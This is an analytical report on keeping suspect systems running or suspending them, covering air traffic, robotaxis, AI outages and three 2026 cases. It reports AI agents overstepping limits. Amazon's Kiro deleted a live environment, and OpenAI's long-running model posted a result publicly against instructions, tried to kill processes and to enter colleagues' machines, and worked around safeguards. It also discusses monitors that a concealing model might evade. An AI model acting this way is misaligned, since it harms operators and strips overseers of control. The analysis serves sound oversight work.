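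The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some didn't complete their journeys until the following weekend. The review estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure, so the fallback had protected people's safety even though it didn't keep the service running normally.

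A bigger manual fallback would have been expensive, while calling the manufacturer sooner would have cost almost nothing. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to reach 80% of the system's capacity. Even if the extra staff prevented the entire loss, they would pay for themselves only if a failure like this happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected them to make more errors, and the review agreed that the expansion wasn't justified.

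### A robotaxi that moved, and others that stopped

NATS could hold aircraft safely on the ground, but a car in traffic often has no equally safe place to stop. After a problem, a self-driving car aims for a stopped state that engineers call its "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this is only a stable stop and, despite the name, may not be the safest option.

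On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already moving again.

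Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company's cars were designed to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay still after others, depending on factors such as the point of impact. The software wrongly classified the collision that led to the recall as a side impact. The car therefore chose its fallback using the same analysis of the scene that had just failed.

A cruder check limited the harm. The woman's legs caused a wheel to slip, and the car slowed to a stop in response, although it never recognised that someone was underneath. Without that check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. An operator should likewise base at least one trigger on a simple measurement that doesn't depend on the suspect system's interpretation of events.

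Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the car still. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. Requiring permission would have helped the pedestrian, but waiting for it can also be dangerous, as it was in San Francisco two years later.

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city, and many traffic lights went dark (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

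In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the requests surged at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

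SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with vehicles. But its account of a city hearing in March 2026 shows why Waymo's percentage is a poor measure of harm. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

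A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. If remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute and 90 arrive, most cars wait only briefly. If 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and a car joining it after half an hour will wait six minutes. The cars can also delay each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order.

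Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they ask for help less often. Asking less often is reasonable for cars with a long safety record, but it would be a bad solution for an untrusted agent, because the operator would be relaxing its checks in conditions the agent has rarely encountered. If the approval queue gets too long, the hospital should instead have the agent attempt fewer risky actions.

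### When an AI service goes down

Most outages of AI services are much shorter than the repair of a car fleet. Anthropic's status page recorded several in early 2026. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) records about two hours and 24 minutes of elevated errors on 25 February. A network fault on 26 and 27 March affected both models until Anthropic moved the work to healthy machines, according to the copy of its report in Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Opus 4.6 elevated rate of errors* (2026) records 83 minutes of elevated errors on 16 April.

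Switching to another model from the same supplier might have worked in April, when the report listed only Opus 4.6, but switching from Opus to Sonnet 4.6 would not have helped in February or March. Models often share the causes of such outages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure problems were the main cause of incidents for language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 serious incidents and recommended more automatic switching to healthy systems.

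A second supplier protects against more of these faults, as long as the two suppliers don't rent the same data centres. It may still lack capacity if thousands of other customers switch to it at once. None of Anthropic's three incident reports records how many customers had a second supplier or what they did during the outage, so it's hard to tell how well this works in practice.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

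On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government intervened. The reported 90-minute deadline for taking them offline comes from Anthropic's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave the deadline but no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic, who may be the same person. A government official told Axios that officials had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the latest model.

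The models stayed online well past that deadline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and doesn't mention the 90 minutes. The developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic took about nine hours from the reported call to suspend access, or a little over four and a half from the written order.

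The order barred access only for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, as Fortune (2026) later reported, it had no effective way to check its users' nationality. It could have used a narrower reduced mode only if it had built one beforehand.

The government acted after Amazon warned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that government testers rejected Anthropic's first changes and that the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

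Users' experience depended on how they reached the model. 9to5Mac reported that new sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to the user's default model or to the older Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Requests from other companies' software also returned errors. The message Willison received recommended Opus 4.8, but a program that wasn't designed to switch models would have stopped working until someone changed it.

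Sessions that end without warning are a particular problem for agents. If the hospital's agent moves a patient's appointment by cancelling the old one and then booking another, and the session ends between the two steps, the patient has no appointment. The agent should book the new appointment first, and a separate program should log each step so that staff can complete any unfinished change.

Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised organisations to start planning for AI models to become unavailable. The plan has to cover long absences as well as short ones, because clerks may be able to work late for one evening but not for 19 days. A second American supplier may not solve the problem, because the government can restrict more than one company. When Fable 5 returned, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was on hold while the company discussed its release with officials.

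### Practising the change and the return

A written plan can contain mistakes that only a rehearsal reveals. During the air traffic failure, NATS briefed airlines and airports through a telephone conference system that couldn't cope with the demand. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's review, realistic testing should have exposed this beforehand. The review recommended regular rehearsals across the aviation industry. A report on a NATS failure in December 2014 had already discussed the industry's lack of planning for major incidents.

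The hospital could switch off its booking agent for two hours on a quiet morning and count how many bookings the clerks complete. Once the first rehearsals go well, it should practise at a busier time, because NATS's failure came on a public holiday, when its specialist was at home. The drill should include calling the supplier to check whether anyone answers.

Staff need to rehearse the return to full service separately. After a day of manual work, the hospital in the earlier example would have 1,325 unfinished actions. Some would be out of date because clerks had already rebooked patients who telephoned. If the agent worked through the old letters, it could cancel those new appointments. Before reconnecting the agent, staff therefore need to remove completed requests from the queue and set aside any request that may have caused the failure.

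The backlog can also send the agent back to manual mode. On its first day back it would have 3,325 actions to complete instead of 2,000, and a monitor set for normal traffic might flag the increase. The hospital can release the backlog in small batches and begin in approval mode. It should also set stricter conditions for returning to normal operation than for leaving it, so that the agent doesn't keep switching back and forth. For example, if it restricts the agent when 2% of sampled bookings are wrong, it might wait to lift the restriction until the rate has stayed below 1% for a week.

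The people who decide whether a service returns to full operation need an honest account of what went wrong. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. Cruise intended to show officials the full video but didn't point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly.

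An attacker may also cause a failure to reach a weaker mode. If the hospital's older model is easier to trick than its new one, anyone who can make the new one return errors can attack the older one instead. The hospital should therefore give the older model less access, and should not let staff skip approvals or share passwords to keep up with the work during a fallback.

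## Three AI systems kept at work under new limits in 2026

The hospital's booking agent is imaginary, but three large organisations made similar decisions about real AI systems in 2026. Amazon kept its engineers' AI coding tools after a series of outages. OpenAI paused a research model that had overstepped its limits, then brought it back for restricted internal use. The Pentagon kept using Claude for months after declaring its supplier a security risk.

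### Amazon's coding tools

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let an AI agent called Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. This account comes from people who spoke to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The Decoder, a technology news site drawing on the same reporting, says the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

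Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person typing commands.

Both explanations may be right. The role apparently gave Kiro broader permissions than it should have had, and Kiro then did something an engineer might have hesitated to do. The same misconfiguration is also more dangerous with an agent that works faster than a person. If an engineer who takes 10 actions a day and an agent that takes 200 both make a destructive mistake once in 10,000 actions, the engineer makes one about every 1,000 days and the agent about every 50. Under either explanation, narrower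 permissions or a second approval would probably have prevented the interruption. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon's online shop also had outages in early March 2026. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. The worst outage lasted six hours, according to *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton business school. An internal briefing that the Financial Times obtained listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents".

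Amazon again objected, stating that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also told Fortune (2026) that the meeting about the outages was a routine weekly review. But in internal documents obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's online store, told staff that a string of incidents in the most severe category needed immediate attention.

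Amazon probably kept the tools for economic reasons. It planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI, and it had cut 16,000 jobs in January. Returning to unassisted coding would have meant more work for fewer people. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant who criticised the speed of the rollout, told Rogelberg that AI deployment "can't be stopped" and that he wasn't arguing against it. Amazon may still have been able to suspend the tools for a few weeks.

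The best-known limit is a reported rule at Amazon, which the company denies having made. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Their engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

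| Point | Press reports, from insiders and documents | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| December interruption | 13 hours, after Kiro deleted an environment | brief, caused by misconfigured access |
| Second AWS outage involving AI | happened | "entirely false" |
| March outages | part of a trend involving AI-assisted changes | one involved an AI tool, none AI-written code |
| Senior approval of AI-assisted changes | required for junior and mid-level engineers | not required |

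Amazon denied creating new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, which could be true even if it required two reviews for every change to its critical systems. The sign-off rule is harder to reconcile with the denial, though Treadwell may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, or adopted only in part.

A rule about critical systems is also easier to enforce than a rule about AI-assisted changes. A senior engineer only knows to look at an AI-assisted change if somebody has labeled it as one. The engineer who followed the outdated wiki acted on a tool's advice and might not have thought of the change as AI-assisted. If every change to a critical system needs two reviews, nobody has to decide how much help the engineer had.

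Such a rule takes a lot of engineers' time, though. If each of 335 systems received ten changes a week and each review took half an hour, two reviews per change would take 3,350 hours a week, or about 84 engineers working full time. Limiting the rule to critical systems and to 90 days keeps the workload manageable. The experiments on reviewers suggest that approvals are worth little if the engineers don't have time to review the changes properly.

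None of these accounts includes outage figures from after the new reviews began, so the effect of the reviews is unknown. A fall in outages would be hard to interpret, because a quieter month usually follows an unusually bad week anyway, and engineers who wait for two reviews deploy fewer changes. A better measure would be the number of serious incidents per 1,000 changes, counted separately for changes made with and without AI.

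### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had better evidence that its model was at fault. In the spring of 2026, the company announced that an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. During limited internal use, the same model repeatedly overstepped its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying.

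In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post a result only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions of the public contest it was working on and posted the result on a public site. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several used it in record-setting entries. The leak did little harm because the method was a technique for training small models faster. If the model had posted customers' data or a password, OpenAI couldn't have taken that back either.

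OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. Safeguards that judged one action at a time were not enough, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. OpenAI therefore paused internal use of the model.

OpenAI brought the model back because it was useful. The persistence that caused the trouble also helps the model solve hard problems, and OpenAI argues that some faults appear only in real use. The model was untrusted but probably not indispensable, since OpenAI doesn't claim that it needed the model and the pause suggests that it could do without it.

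Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the incidents.
- It retrained the model. Among other things, it found that the model remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and trained it to remember them better.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue after a false alarm.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and of when the monitor had stepped in.

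OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited internal access, and after several weeks it had observed no serious circumvention. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

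This is encouraging, but a small set of replays cannot establish a low failure rate. Suppose OpenAI replayed 30 serious incidents and the monitor caught them all. By the rule of three, the monitor could still miss up to 10% of similar incidents. OpenAI also notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the recreated setting is imperfect.

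The label "low severity" is also debatable. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Neither action did much damage, partly because of luck and other barriers. An operator should grade a missed action by the damage it could have done as well as the damage it did.

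The monitor's task may also have been easier than it would be with a hostile system. In one of the original incidents, the model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was working around a safeguard. The monitor may miss a model that conceals its purpose. The user decides whether to resume a paused session, and may be too quick to call an alarm false because they want the task finished.

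It is unclear whether better scores on the new tests after retraining mean better behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI reports that improving on tests based on real incidents did lead to safer behaviour in use. But Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found, in experiments on older Claude models, that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

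Other training in the same experiments carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own rate of misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. OpenAI's training in remembering instructions is probably closer to this broader training than to drilling the model on past incidents, since a model needs to remember instructions in every long task. This is only a guess, because the experiments didn't cover memory in long sessions.

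OpenAI could check whether the retraining works beyond the incidents that guided it by holding some back. With 20 known incidents, it could use ten to guide the retraining and test the model on the other ten, without the monitor. If the model improved only on the first ten, the repair would be narrow. Even an improvement on all 20 wouldn't show how the model behaves in kinds of situation that haven't yet occurred. OpenAI changed the training, the monitor and the users' tools together, so its published result can't show how much each contributed. If the replays used the retrained model, then retraining did not remove all the misbehaviour, because the monitor still caught some.

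OpenAI is the only source for this account. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, after its agents took unauthorised actions, and that it has resumed most of this work. The article also reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A few good weeks for one model are therefore weak evidence about a company's other agents.

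### The Pentagon and Claude

In late 2024 Claude became the first advanced language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that act without human control. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, and on 27 February Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

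The Pentagon mainly distrusted the supplier, Anthropic. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He also doubted that the company would leave its software running, citing an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports this from a later court opinion, and adds that Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and denied having a back door or a remote kill switch.

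In court in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned that Anthropic might draw new red lines. One judge suggested that the Pentagon would worry about an unpredictable model even without the kill-switch argument. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that the judges' concern that nobody can fully see how Claude works applies to other companies' models too. Nobody showed that Claude had a fault, so the case is poor evidence about how to contain a defective model, though it is good evidence about the drawbacks of removing a model.

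The Pentagon couldn't remove Claude immediately because it had no substitute ready. Before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, an official admitted to Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work. Michael told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's leadership was shocked that it might depend on one supplier. The military was also at war with Iran, and sources told CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*) that it was using Claude in the conflict. One said the model's main task was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports.

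Installing a different model was the easy part of replacing Claude, according to a source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on the secure networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that the rest would take longer because engineers had to undo each connection between Claude and other software, and any replacement had to pass security reviews. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude.

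The staff also had to adjust. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, worried that the bias would get slightly worse early in the transition. People who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers to double-check. With a new model, they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. An operator who replaces a suspect model should therefore expect reviewers to be less effective for a while, even if the new model is better.

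### The removal order and its exemptions

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered all units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, starting with critical systems such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, which then had to certify that they had stopped using the products on Pentagon work.

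Davies allowed exemptions only for "mission-critical activities" in support of national security where "no viable alternative exists". Only she could grant one, and the unit requesting it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. This is a sensible design for an indispensable system because the unit has to prove its need and someone outside the unit decides. But neither CBS News nor *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) mentions an expiry date for the exemptions.

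Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected a flurry of requests. Both reports date from March, too early to show how many Davies granted. A presidential memorandum in June also allowed limited waivers. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* links one waiver to the reported use of Claude Mythos, a more advanced Anthropic model, at the National Security Agency. The government was apparently willing to keep using a supplier it distrusted when the need was great enough.

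The order set an end date for most units, and the reports mention no limits on how they could use Claude until then. The Pentagon could, for example, have refused updates during the phase-out and kept using a version it had already tested. That would have addressed its worry that Anthropic might change the model, though it would have meant using a slightly outdated one for six months.

### How the removal went

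The final date moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced the changes through internal memos:

| Order | Date of order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo | 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force laboratory's notice to its contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

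The second memo was nearly identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an "unacceptable supply chain risk". A judge had blocked one version of that designation a week earlier, which may explain the change, though Breaking Defense gives no reason for it. Each layer of the organisation took time to pass the order down. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, and its research laboratory issued a notice seven weeks later.

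The laboratory told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August. This was difficult because software companies buy from one another, and a customer may not know that a program it uses depends on Claude. An inventory made before the dispute would have saved some time. Some units could move much faster. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) quotes a colonel who, by 20 March, had already ruled out Claude for the Marines' use of Maven.

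*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the transition was complete. The Russian report *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (BFM.ru, 2026) had given the same figure on 26 August. If the Pentagon had removed 90% at a steady pace in the 180 days between Hegseth's announcement and 26 August, it would have reached about 97% by 10 September. The last tenth may have been the hardest to remove, or the figure may have been rough. The two reports may also have counted different things, since BFM.ru refers to Anthropic's products and Michael was discussing classified systems.

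On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of that report, puts the delay at about two months, while *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts it at more than a month. The BBC's report came 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline, so the Spanish outlet's figure is closer. The final deadline was 29 September, so by that date the Pentagon was at most six days late and may have been on time.

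Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The Korean summary attributes the late finish to Claude's presence in several systems and lists Maven among those that had used it. Both accounts could be right if Palantir changed the platform's main model early but some units kept older workflows that still used Claude. An operator should accept a removal as complete only after checking network logs for remaining traffic to the old model.

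It's also hard to tell how much the military lost by switching. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in the change going well. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. But that official attributed the difference to restrictions on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where staff couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison isn't evidence that the new models are worse.

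### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported, and ruled fully for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026). In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's supporting record "slim". The Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted.

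The removal continued because the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation. MLex (2026) quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war. The war was therefore a reason for the court not to delay Claude's removal, even though it also gave the Pentagon a reason to keep using Claude.

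The same court upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had denied having a kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

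Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Her distinction is important for other operators because a limit stated in a contract is easier to plan for than a hidden one. The customer can find out in advance which tasks the model won't do and use something else for those.

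The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" rather than inquire in detail into each contractor's use of Claude. A complete ban avoids arguments about which uses are safe, but it saved less work than a "clean break" might seem to, because the contractors still had to find every use before they could remove it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic eventually wins, agencies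 and contractors may have to undo some of the removal.

### What made the systems hard to stop

OpenAI's model was the easiest of these systems to stop, even though it had solved a famous mathematical problem. It was in limited internal use, and OpenAI describes no outside service that depended on it. Many engineers used Amazon's tools every day, so stopping them would have slowed many teams, but the company could still tighten the rules for its most important systems first. The Pentagon was in the worst position because it had only one approved model, other software was built around that model, and a war was in progress.

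These differences came largely from earlier decisions about deployment. Michael said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. Approving a second model in 2025 would have taken the Pentagon some money and staff time but made the removal faster. OpenAI's pause probably caused little disruption because the company had kept access limited while it learned how the model behaved.

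Three cases are too few to establish how often it is safe to keep a suspect system running. Even if all three were successes and a random sample of such decisions, a failure rate of 63% would still produce three successes in a row about one time in twenty. The sample is also not random. Reporters covered Amazon because of an outage and the Pentagon because of a political fight, and OpenAI chose to publish its own experience.

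The cases also don't show how the organisations would have fared without these systems. Without its coding tools, Amazon might have had fewer outages, or it might have had just as many and finished less work. The Pentagon might have lost little or a great deal by stopping in March. An operator could estimate the effect by switching the system off for randomly chosen teams and comparing their results with those of the other teams, but none of the three organisations is known to have tried this.

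## The Boeing 737 MAX and the Post Office's Horizon, kept in service with known faults

The leaks and company statements about the three cases from 2026 leave large gaps. Official investigators have had years to examine two older systems that stayed in service with known faults. These were a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX and Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, and neither used modern AI.

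### One faulty sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a threshold. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. If the sensor's reading was falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

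FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* quotes the official explanation that Boeing relied on a single sensor because its safety analysis had not rated the risk as catastrophic. Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one. It changed MCAS during flight tests but didn't redo the analysis, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

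On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had removed it from their manual with the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, telling pilots to use the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure if the tail moved unexpectedly. The FAA had removed the name MCAS from a draft. It later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency, when recognising the problem mattered more than diagnosing it.

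Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was clearly insufficient. She argued that an MCAS failure caused by a bad sensor looked different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and that the directive required no training in telling them apart.

### How the FAA arrived at 15 crashes

On 3 December the FAA estimated what would happen if Boeing never repaired MCAS. Its method follows a chain of events and multiplies the probabilities. In simplified form,

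expected crashes = number of sensor faults × share of crews that fail to respond correctly.

The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail. On that assumption, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over about 30 years, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The number of crashes is 770 times the 0.02 at which the FAA has to issue at least a directive to airlines.

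The House committee described this as one crash every two years, which is the average over the fleet's whole life. Fewer than 400 of the 4,800 aircraft were flying at the time, and the FAA expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019, so the risk over the seven months until then was the more relevant figure.

We can estimate it from the FAA's own numbers. If one crew in 100 fails and 15.4 aircraft crash, there must be about 1,540 sensor faults over the fleet's life, or roughly one for every 94 years that an aircraft is in service. An average fleet of 400 would have about 2.5 faults in seven months. The risk of a crash then depends almost entirely on the crews:

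| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash within seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 71% |

Waiting for the repair would lead to about five deaths on average under the FAA's assumption, or about 240 if half of all crews failed.

On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. By this rough calculation, the FAA should have expected about one sensor fault between its December estimate and that date, and one occurred. Its forecast of the faults may therefore have been fairly good, but it probably greatly overestimated how well the safeguard would work, although a single crash can't prove that.

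### Ten seconds in a simulator

According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, said the FAA had concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, amid a "cacophony" of alarms.

FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds, but Boeing had evidence against this. In late 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA.

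A figure like 1 in 100 can be based on very little evidence. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian about a different analysis, for which he needed to estimate the chance that pilots would mishandle a failure. He asked several FAA pilots, got very different answers and settled on 1 in 100. Jones said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

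The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the method had no apparent way to assess crews' reliability properly and no guidance on handling uncertainty. The FAA had one recognised expert in the method, and the agency refused to discuss the MAX estimate with the reviewers. An analyst could have addressed the uncertainty by adding two rows to a table, as above.

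### The case for letting the MAX fly

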